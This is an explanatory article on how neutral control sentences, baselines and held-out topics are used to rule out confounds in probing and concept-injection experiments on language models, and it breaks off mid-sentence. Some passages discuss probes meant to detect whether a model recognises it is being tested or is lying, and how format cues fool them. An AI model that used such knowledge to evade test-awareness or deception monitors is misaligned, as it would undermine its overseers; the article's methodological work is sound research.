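# Topic-neutral control sentences in probing and localisation experiments on language models

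## What neutral control sentences are and what they are meant to exclude

Neutral control sentences are short, plain statements about everyday matters, such as "The dog barks loudly". Researchers studying the inner workings of language models use them when they want the text itself to affect a measurement as little as possible. They often draw the sentences from a fixed list. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, draw nine at a time from a list of 100. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, draw ten from a list of the same size, with entries such as "The squirrel gathers nuts".

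The measurements use a model's internal numbers to test whether it represents something such as grief, dishonesty, or the fact that someone is testing it. Text about grief differs from other text in many ways besides being about grief, and any of those differences can affect the numbers. Neutral sentences are one way to keep those other differences from affecting the result.

### Activations, probes and injected concepts

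A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The larger of the two OLMo 3 models that Rubin and colleagues use has 64 layers, and each activation contains 5,120 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running activation for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The activation at a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all layers up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

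A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activations, and fits the probe to tell them apart. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activation's entries. High accuracy on new examples means that the property is decodable from the activations, but not that the model uses it, since activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

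A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in its place. The difference should be specific to the original word.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add to it too. This is injection: the text stays the same, and the researcher adds a concept vector to the activations of chosen tokens. Rubin and colleagues write the operation as

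h ← h + α · r · v

where h is the token's activation, v is the vector scaled to length one, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 4 the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation. Later layers can then carry the change to other tokens. Lindsey used injection to find out whether models notice such interference and can name the concept.

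### A probe for grief

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for grief on activations from stories in which someone mourns and stories in which nobody does, and the probe sorts new stories almost perfectly. Mourning in stories often takes place in hospitals or at funerals, so a probe that detected only those settings would do nearly as well. It would wrongly detect grief in a nurse's shift rota and miss it in a story about a man who comes across his late wife's handwriting on a shopping list. Testing on the new stories would not reveal this problem, because they come from the same source as the training stories.

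*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but are not necessary to it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examined representations that did not contain the concept's own feature. Probes still did better than chance whenever a correlated feature was present, and their accuracy rose as the correlation grew.

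### The confounds

Neutral text most directly addresses topic, the confound in the grief example. A single word can be a closely related confound. If the text contains "coffin", a probe or a model may respond only to that word. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) checks for this in a task where a model must say which of several items received an injected concept. When the researchers wrote the concept words into the text and injected nothing, the model's accuracy at picking them out stayed low, so the words alone could not account for its success with injections.

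Style, format and length are another group of confounds. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the two differ in much more than purpose. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova matched the lengths, trained the probe, and then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the rigid template had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe was responding to format rather than style. After training on data in which format and purpose varied independently, the error rate fell to 7.2%.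 The experiment used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The phrasing of an instruction can greatly change a probe direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text identical to the byte and changed only the words that framed it as a test or as ordinary use. Directions built from the same framing on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.37 across different framings.

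When a model must choose among several sentences, their position in the prompt is a confound, because the model may favour early or late sentences regardless of content. Hahami and colleagues address this by injecting into each of the ten sentences in turn while keeping the list fixed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the same rotation and gives the same reason for it.

An injection may also disturb the network in general ways unrelated to the concept. Hahami and colleagues injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, after correction for its existing preference for "no", the model appeared to be right 97.3% of the time. They then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's score for "yes" over "no"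 rose by 3.22 points on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts, which shows that the injection had pushed the model towards "yes" in general.

Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no rise in affirmative answers. The two results are compatible, because Lindsey counted answers while Hahami and colleagues measured scores, and a score can change without changing the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses a different control, random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. Accuracy with these stayed below chance, so the length of the added vector alone does not explain success on that task.

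A pool of short, similar control sentences helps rule out topic, single words, style and length as explanations for a result. It does not control for position, which depends on the layout of the prompt, or for general disturbance, which the intervention causes, so these need separate controls.

### Three jobs for neutral text

The word "neutral" covers three uses that are easy to run together.

A neutral sentence can serve as a carrier, which the model reads or copies while the researcher manipulates something else. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the model writes out a given sentence under an instruction to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and the researcher looks for aquariums in the activations on the sentence's tokens. The sentence doesn't mention aquariums, so any trace of them must have another source. Sentence lists such as those of Hahami and colleagues are also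 carriers, but much of the protection there comes from using the same ten sentences wherever the injection goes. Their content therefore cannot explain why the model's answer follows the injection, and this would hold even if all ten sentences were about funerals. Neutrality also prevents a sentence's subject from attracting the model's choice and the text from evoking the injected concept.

To isolate a concept, researchers subtract the average activation on neutral material, which serves as a baseline. This material is often a set of unrelated words, each placed in the same stock phrase, rather than a set of sentences. Hahami and colleagues use 50 such words, Rubin and colleagues use 99, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 100 common nouns. The subtraction removes the activation that the phrase produces regardless of the word in it.

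Neutral text can also show how a probe scores when the property it is meant to detect is absent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, takes each probe's median score on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and subtracts it from the probe's other scores, so an adjusted score of zero is what the probe typically gives an everyday request.

Unlike these neutral texts, which are remote from the concept in every respect, a matched control differs from text about the concept in only one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but only one has wording that suggests a test. For the grief probe, "The dog barks loudly" is neutral text. A matched control is a story set in a hospital where nobody mourns, which, unlike the dog sentence,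 would reveal whether the probe detects hospitals instead of grief.

### Two senses of localisation

In injection experiments, localisation means identifying which part of the text the researcher altered. Rubin and colleagues show the model nine numbered sentences, inject a vector into one of them, and ask the model which one it was. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. They also train a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activation at the last token, to compare what the activations contain with what the model reports.

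Elsewhere in the field, localisation means finding which parts of a network serve a function, such as the layer or component that supplies a stored fact or produces a refusal. Barez and colleagues define knowledge localisation as the search for where a piece of information or a behaviour is most causally relevant. Researchers change a component's activations or weights and observe whether the behaviour changes.

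In practice, the two kinds of experiment differ in whether the correct answer is known in advance. A researcher who places an injection in a sentence knows which sentence is correct and can count errors. When researchers look for the units that serve a function, they don't know in advance which units those are, and their analysis may find one pathway while missing others that do the same work. Injection experiments use neutral sentences as the text that receives the injection. In the search for units, neutral sentences can serve as a contrast because they don't require the function.

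### Controls on the probe itself

Researchers debated controls for probes well before the first concept-injection experiments, but that debate concerned a different confound. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads structure from the activations or memorises the training examples. They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

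| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network was a tenth of a point more accurate but had a far greater capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. Tagging accuracy was slightly higher with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the identity of the word easier to read.

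Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the reasoning behind selectivity. On their account, a probe estimates mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the best probe available, however complex it is. Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation when learning words depends on it.

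In place of control tasks they proposed control functions. A control function c strips something from the activation R, in their case the context of the word, and the researcher measures what is lost about the property T:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For part of speech, the language model BERT showed a gain over fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9%. FastText gives a word the same vector in every context.

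Their argument also implies, as they acknowledged, that a perfect probe reveals facts about language and none about the model, because activations that preserve the whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, which restores some of the case for simple probes, but they left ease of extraction undefined. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later weakened the case for control tasks by showing that the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one.

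Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, controlled the data used to train the model itself. They took a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this control dataset, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting models about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so a model can encode a property that its task does not require. The probes did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When one model started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

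None of these methods can replace neutral text. A control task keeps the sentences but randomises their labels, and the faulty grief probe could pass it easily because hospitals are a real pattern in the stories, which makes them easier to learn than random labels. A control function of the kind Pimentel and colleagues used would remove context but leave the topic in place. A control dataset tests whether a model encodes only what its training task demands.

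Control tasks remain in use, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Barez and colleagues list them among six current standards for probing studies. The others are to prefer the simplest adequate probe, test by intervention whether the property matters to the model's behaviour, report results across layers, distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and check stability across random seeds and data splits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats a probe result as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

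Researchers do not use controls consistently. Noël observes that they have not extended control tasks to directions built by subtracting averages, which is how they make most concept vectors. When Noël applied adapted controls to published probes for test recognition, directions with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. None of the six standards includes trying a probe on text about a different subject.

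## How topic leaks into probes for other properties

If a probe has partly learned the topic of its training text, its accuracy should fall when the topic changes. Researchers have measured this drop for more than a dozen properties, and it varies widely. Probes that detect swapped words score almost as well on new topics, while probes that detect which side an argument takes lose about a fifth of their score.

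### Training on one topic and testing on others

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, proposed a general procedure for measuring the fall:

1. Fit a topic model to the dataset. This is a statistical method that groups sentences according to which words tend to occur together, and here it sorts them into n topics.
2. Divide each topic into five parts. Train a probe on four parts of one topic, then test it on the fifth part (the seen score) and on one part of every other topic (the unseen scores). Repeat for every part and every topic.
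3. Subtract the average unseen score from the average seen score. A clear difference suggests that the probe relied on topic.

The number of topics is arbitrary, so they ran the procedure with ten topic models, set to find between 5 and 50 topics. When a topic contained too few examples of one label, they merged it with an unrelated topic. They point out that merging can hide a difference between seen and unseen topics but cannot create one.

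Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher applied the procedure to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. For comparison, they trained probes on random vectors and on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence discards word order, and they assume that the remaining information is mainly about topic.

The first task, bigram shift, was a check on the method. The probe must tell whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. Swapping them leaves the sentence with the same words, so its topic doesn't help the probe. In the second task, the probe must tell whether an expression such as "blow your own trumpet" is figurative or literal. The scores below are AUC values, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect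 ranking gives 1.

| Representation | Swapped words, seen | Swapped words, unseen | Idioms, seen | Idioms, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| GloVe | 0.509 | 0.501 | 0.775 | 0.657 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.861 | 0.771 |
| RoBERTa, best layer | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.788 |

Detecting swapped words hardly depended on topic. The difference was at most 0.026 at every layer of both models, and usually about 0.01. Idiom detection depended on topic much more, with differences between 0.088 and 0.133 across the layers.

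The results support a weaker claim than Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's conclusion that the two models distinguish idioms primarily by topic. On unseen topics, the best BERT layer still scored 0.771, well above GloVe's 0.657, so much of the useful information was not specific to a topic. The dataset contains only 53 expressions, and sentences with the same expression tend to fall into the same topics, so a new topic often brings new expressions, which may explain some of the loss. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge this overlap. The idiom dataset was also small, at 2,566 sentences compared with about 120,000 for swapped words, and scores varied widely between topics.

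They ran eight more tasks, most of them grammatical. At BERT's best layer, the difference ranged from 0.013 for detecting a replaced noun or verb to 0.048 for telling whether a sentence's object was singular or plural. For tense it was 0.035. GloVe scored 0.928 on tense with seen topics, which casts some doubt on the assumption that GloVe measures topic. It has separate vectors for "walks" and "walked", so single words can reveal tense whatever the sentence is about.

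### Which properties lose most

A topic model's groups can be hard to interpret. *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024) avoids this problem by using 25,492 arguments already sorted into eight issues, such as gun control and nuclear energy. The training and test sets cover the same issues in the in-topic condition and share none in the cross-topic condition.

In their first experiment, they trained linear probes on seven language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and on GloVe. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On new topics, F1 fell by an average of 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical links between words, 4.5 for names of people, places and organisations, and 11.0 for stance, meaning whether an argument is for, against or neutral.

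The order makes sense because nouns work much the same way in any debate, while words that mark a supporter of gun control are little help in judging an argument about nuclear energy. New vocabulary explains part of the loss on names. The share of test names absent from training rose from 35% in the in-topic condition to 49% in the cross-topic condition, and probes did worse on such names in both conditions.

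Larger models did not close the gap between familiar and new topics. On stance with familiar topics, Llama-2, with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.8, compared with 54.8 for ALBERT, a model about a thousand times smaller. On new topics, Llama-2 fell to 44.2 and ALBERT to 45.9. Removing duplicates from the training data raised the score of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on new topics from 41.6 to 50.4.

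In the second experiment, Waldis and colleagues removed information about topic from the activations. They first scored how specific each word w was to a topic t:

r(w) = max over t of log( odds of w in t / odds of w outside t )

They sorted words into low, medium and high specificity and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from a word's activation. Then they removed the directions this classifier used from the activations and retrained the original probes. Of the seven models, RoBERTa and GloVe had the largest drops in probe scores. BERT, ALBERT and BART depended less on specificity information, and BART's score for grammatical links rose by 3.2 points.

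Removing topic information can also lower a probe's performance for reasons unrelated to topic. In DeBERTa, a successor to RoBERTa, the removal hurt grammatical tasks more than the others, even though grammatical properties had transferred almost fully to new topics. This is probably because topic-specific words are mostly nouns and other content words, so the directions that mark them also carry grammatical information.

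The third experiment trained five of the models to recognise stance and then repeated the probes. The models still did worse on new topics, averaging 56.3 against 66.3 on topics seen in training. Stance training also made the other three properties harder to read from the activations. The average probe score for those properties fell by 20.4 points after in-topic training and by 17.1 after cross-topic training.

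### When another feature is stronger

All these probes learned from labelled examples. Some probes learn without labels, which makes them more vulnerable, since nothing in their training specifies which property the researcher wants. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a method of this kind that looks for a model's knowledge of what is true. The researcher writes each example twice, for instance a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

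[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probability of 0.5 for both. Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other feature that gives one version a high score and the other a low one.

Farquhar and colleagues had shown in 2023 that CCS can go wrong when half of the prompts end in one random word and the rest in another. The probe then often sorts the reviews by the added word. This is surprising at first, because both versions of a review contain the same added word, which should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features, so the effect of changing "positive" to "negative" depends on the added word. In simplified form, the difference between the activations of the two versions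 is

d = s + wⱼ ± k

where s is the usual effect of changing the label, wⱼ is the extra effect when the prompt contains added word j, and k is the model's knowledge, with a sign that depends on the correct answer. CCS normally subtracts the average over the whole dataset, which is s + ½(w₁ + w₂). That leaves ±k ± ½(w₁ − w₂), and if the second part is larger, the probe learns the word.

Cluster-Norm instead subtracts averages within groups of similar examples. To form the groups, Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two versions of each review, which should cancel both the label and the knowledge of whether that label is correct. A clustering algorithm then groups the reviews by the remaining differences, such as the added word. Within a group that shares that word, the average difference is s + wⱼ, so subtracting it leaves ±k. The full derivation also includes an interaction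 between the added word and knowledge, which neither method removes.

On the language model Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.77. A second unsupervised method, which uses the direction of greatest variation, improved from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 0.94. When the distraction was the stated opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the second method improved only from 0.68 to 0.69. Cluster-Norm did not improve accuracy when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, for example by asking for a professor's answers, because those instructions change the knowledge signal itself.

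These distractions are words and opinions, so the experiments do not measure topic leakage directly. But the derivation is not specific to added words, so a dataset that mixes two very different topics could mislead an unsupervised probe in the same way.

### Tests on newer models

The studies above are from 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *CG-Probes*, using Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. They built probes on four current embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, for three properties that oncologists helped define. Medical urgency and psychological urgency grade what a patient reports, while topic sensitivity grades how distressing the subject is, from parking and appointments up to prognosis and end of life.

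Each probe was the average for high-grade queries minus the average for low-grade queries. The researchers compared queries on the same topic wherever they could, to keep topic out of that difference, and tested the probes on topics absent from training. For topic sensitivity, they mostly could not match queries by topic, so they subtracted the average of all low-grade queries, which are administrative.

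| Property | High-grade queries with a same-topic comparison | Variance in scores explained by topic | Agreement with oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 100% | 12% | 0.65 |
| Psychological urgency | 95% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Topic sensitivity | 18% | 81% | 0.49 |

Agreement here is a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that the third probe mainly learned to tell clinical text from administrative text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the third probe's target property concerns subject matter by definition and would correlate with topic however they built the probe. But their shuffled-label check, a form of control task, did not reveal the problem, because all three probes fell to chance on it.

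Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on seven embedding models, including three from the recent Qwen3 family, to grade learners' language proficiency from their essays. The average weighted kappa was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same nine collections, and 0.379 when the researchers held out a whole collection. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage over it. The collections differ in topic, language, type of task and method of grading, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

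Other recent probes performed well when surface cues were misleading or the topic changed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, they were right 79.1% of the time, while classifiers that used only the text reached about 62%. In *Rift* (2026), a probe that distinguishes honest answers from lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, each subject had only 12 facts. The researchers also left transfer between formats for later work, so a shared format could account for some of this success.

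### Choosing control text

Testing a probe on a single set of neutral sentences could miss the leaks that these tests found, because such sentences, like the dog sentence for the grief probe, contain neither the property nor the topic that stands in for it. Adding more of them would not help. Held-out topics can reveal the leak, as long as each includes text with and without the property. For example, a grief probe that detects hospitals would give low scores to stories set in a bus depot, whether or not they included mourning.

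Neutral text can even cause topic leakage if it serves as the low end of the scale during training. The administrative queries in the cancer study were used in roughly this way. They differed from the sensitive queries in nearly every respect, and the resulting direction reflected the most obvious difference.

Testing a probe on held-out topics only shows whether it depends on topic. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined probes that separated true from false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes reversed the labels on negated statements, marking the true ones as false. Testing on new topics would not have revealed this if every test sentence had been affirmative. Researchers therefore need to hold out whatever they suspect the probe has learned. For a grammaticality probe, that can be a type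 of error. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes still worked on grammatical phenomena they had not been trained on, though less accurately than on those they had.

A poor score on a new topic is also ambiguous, because the model may have no general representation of the property or the probe may have learned a narrow one from narrow training text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training on several domains together recovered a general direction for truth even where probes trained on one domain failed on another. A researcher whose grief probe fails on text set at a bus depot should retrain it on mourning in many settings, and test it on a setting left out of training, before concluding that the model has no general representation of grief.

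## Neutral text subtracted from concept vectors

A concept vector is usually the difference between two average activations, so what it represents depends partly on what the researcher subtracts. In the cancer study, the vector for distressing subjects mostly reflected the contrast with administrative queries. Researchers clean concept vectors with neutral material mainly by subtracting the average activation on a set of baseline words, or by removing the directions in which activations on neutral text vary most.

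### Subtracting the average of baseline words

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, asked whether a model that reads both text and images represents a word and a picture of the same thing in similar ways. Their vector for a word w is

v(w) = a(w) − b

where a(w) is the word's activation at a given layer, averaged over its tokens, and b is the average of a over 100 baseline words. They took the words from Lindsey's paper on introspection. The list includes "gondola", "glacier" and "knowledge".

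They explain the subtraction by treating each activation as the sum of a part common to all words and a part specific to the word. If the common part is large, the activations for all words are similar. Suppose the common part is (10, 0), "apple" adds (0, 1) and "orange" adds (0, −1). The activations are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the specific parts point in opposite directions. Subtracting (10, 0) from both activations lowers the similarity to −1.

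The contents of the common part depend on where the researcher reads the activation. Wybitul and colleagues send the word alone as a user's message and read the activation on the word, because early layers have not yet passed information about it to other tokens. Lindsey adds "Tell me about" to the prompt and reads the activation on the last token before the model's answer, so the common part also includes the effect of the model being about to reply.

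To test their vectors, Wybitul and colleagues adjusted a plain grey image until its activations in the model Gemma 3 4B resembled the vector for a word. They then showed the image to GPT-5 and asked what it depicted. When told that the image showed an animal, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in images made from first-layer vectors. The vectors therefore contain information specific to the word, but the experiment did not include vectors without the subtraction, so it does not show how much the baseline contributed. In Gemma's middle layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to images of random noise than to photographs of either fruit, so the subtraction does not make every similarity meaningful.

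### How the choice of baseline matters

The introspection experiments use baselines of 50 to 100 words, and the exact number does not matter much. If the words are roughly a random sample, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of words. The error is about 14% of the typical variation between single words with 50 words, and 10% with 100.

Small flaws in a list matter even less. "Marble" and "butterfly" each appear twice in the list that Wybitul and colleagues print, and "anger", "dog" and "bicycle" are also among the concepts they test. Including a concept in its own baseline might seem to cancel part of it. But if m is the average of the other 99 entries, the vector becomes

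a − (a + 99m)/100 = 0.99(a − m)

This is 1% shorter than it would be with only the other 99 entries in the baseline, and it points in the same direction.

The kind of words on the list matters more, because it determines which properties cancel. The 100 words are nearly all nouns, so subtracting their average from the activation for "grief" removes most of what comes from being a noun. A grammatical difference can remain for "swimming" or "loud", which Wybitul and colleagues also test. A baseline of general English vocabulary, which includes verbs and adjectives, would leave some trace of being a noun in the vector for "grief". The table gives the expected result for four possible baselines.

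| Subtracted from activations for grief | What should largely cancel | What can remain besides grief |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated nouns | The prompt, being a noun | Being an emotion, associations such as hospitals |
| General vocabulary | The prompt | Being a noun, being an emotion, associations |
| Other emotions | The prompt, being an emotion | Associations specific to grief |
| The same scenes without grief | Setting, characters, form | Events and words that convey the grief |

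Changing the baseline from b₁ to b₂ shifts every concept vector by the same amount, b₁ − b₂. The difference between the vectors for "grief" and "anger" is therefore the same with either baseline. When researchers inject such vectors, a poorly chosen baseline could affect whether the model reports that something is unusual, because every vector contains the same unwanted offset. A poor baseline is less likely to explain why the model names the right concept, since the offset doesn't distinguish one concept from another.

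### Balancing topics before subtracting

The third row of the table corresponds to the baseline in Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built a vector for each of 171 emotions as follows:

1. They had Claude write 12 short stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. In each story, a character experiences the emotion.
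2. They recorded Claude's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.
4. They removed from each vector the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral transcripts.

Step 1 already does much of the work of controlling for topic. Suppose the activation for a story about emotion i and topic j is

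h = m + eᵢ + tⱼ + xᵢⱼ

where m is common to all stories, eᵢ comes from the emotion, tⱼ from the topic, and xᵢⱼ from that particular combination. Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so the average of tⱼ is the same for all 171 emotions. It disappears in step 3 along with m.

The average of xᵢⱼ over topics does not disappear if it differs between emotions. The researchers choose the topic, but Claude generates the details that convey the emotion. A grief story about a missed train might have a character miss the train to a funeral, and one about a new job might have the character start a week after a death in the family. Funerals could then be more common in grief stories than in others, even though every emotion has the same topics. Balancing the topics removes the effect of the assigned topics, but not the effect of material Claude tends to add for a particular emotion.

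### Projecting out neutral components

Sofroniew and colleagues added step 4 because they found that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the model's activation along the vectors. They recorded activations on the neutral transcripts and computed the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. They kept enough components to account for 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector v:

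v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v

The columns of U are the neutral components, which have unit length and are orthogonal to each other. Uᵀv gives the coordinate of v along each component, and UUᵀv is the part of v made up of those components. Subtracting UUᵀv from v leaves only the part orthogonal to all the neutral components.

For example, let v = (3, 4) and let the only neutral component be (1, 0). The part of v along that component is (3, 0), and subtracting it gives v′ = (0, 4).

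Subtracting a neutral average of (1, 0) instead would leave (2, 4), which still extends along the first axis. Projection deletes all 3 units along that axis, even if 2 of them came from emotion and only 1 from a confound. This is a risk because a direction that varies in neutral text can also carry emotional information. For example, neutral messages might differ in urgency, which also helps distinguish panic from calm.

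The same example shows why projection can reduce noise. A token's emotion score is the dot product of the vector and the token's activation. For two neutral tokens with activations (5, 0) and (−5, 0), the original vector gives scores of 15 and −15, while the cleaned vector gives 0 for both. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly report that projection reduced some of the fluctuation in scores from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held with the original vectors.

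They also say that the cleaned vectors probably still reflect some confounds in the dataset. One reason is that projection can only remove a confound that varies strongly in the neutral text. Their neutral transcripts are conversations with an AI assistant, while the emotion vectors come from fiction. Funerals probably account for little of the variation among neutral conversations, so any funeral-related part of the grief vector would mostly survive. Projecting out more components would remove more confounds, but also more of any emotional information along those components.

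Other checks in the study address confounds more directly. In one, the researchers changed only a number in a message, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion scores changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, and topic and format could not explain the change because they stayed the same. In another, the researchers used 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has just died. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly.

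The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities while they added an emotion vector to the activations on some of the activities. They scored the choices with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, though a confound contained in a vector could contribute to the effect.

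### Raw and cleaned vectors in Gemma

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, so that as far as possible only the model processing them changed. Anthropic had published its prompt for generating neutral dialogues but not the dialogues, so Hollowell used the prompt to generate 500 new ones, five for each of the 100 topics, and screened them for emotional content. Projecting out the dialogues' main components removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors.

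Hollowell then found the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared them with human ratings of 45 of the emotions. The first component should match valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second should match arousal (how activated a person feels). The table gives the correlations with and without the projection. The first two rows come from layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two come from the input embeddings, the fixed vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer.

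| Correlation with human ratings | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Valence, input embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Arousal, input embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, the projection slightly improved the match with human ratings. The gains are small compared with the uncertainty from having only 45 emotions, since the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. A direct test of the difference between the raw and cleaned correlations could be more precise, because both use the same emotions. In the input embeddings, the projection improved the match for valence but worsened it for arousal.

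The raw vectors also helped to resolve a disagreement with Sun and colleagues, who had studied three other models and found no single component that matched arousal well. Hollowell's raw vectors did have such a component, so the projection had not created it. The difference more likely came from the number of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43.

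These correlations test how the emotions are arranged relative to one another, but they don't test for confounds, and a wording confound could be part of that arrangement. The input embeddings contain no information about context, yet they reproduced much of the structure found at layer 31. For example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 at layer 31. The emotion words are unlikely to explain this, because none of the 300 stories that Hollowell checked used its own emotion word or an obvious variant. But the rest of the vocabulary differed enough between emotions to produce much of the pattern.

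Hollowell also ran the cleaned vectors on 47,274 documents from other sources, and the results were mixed:

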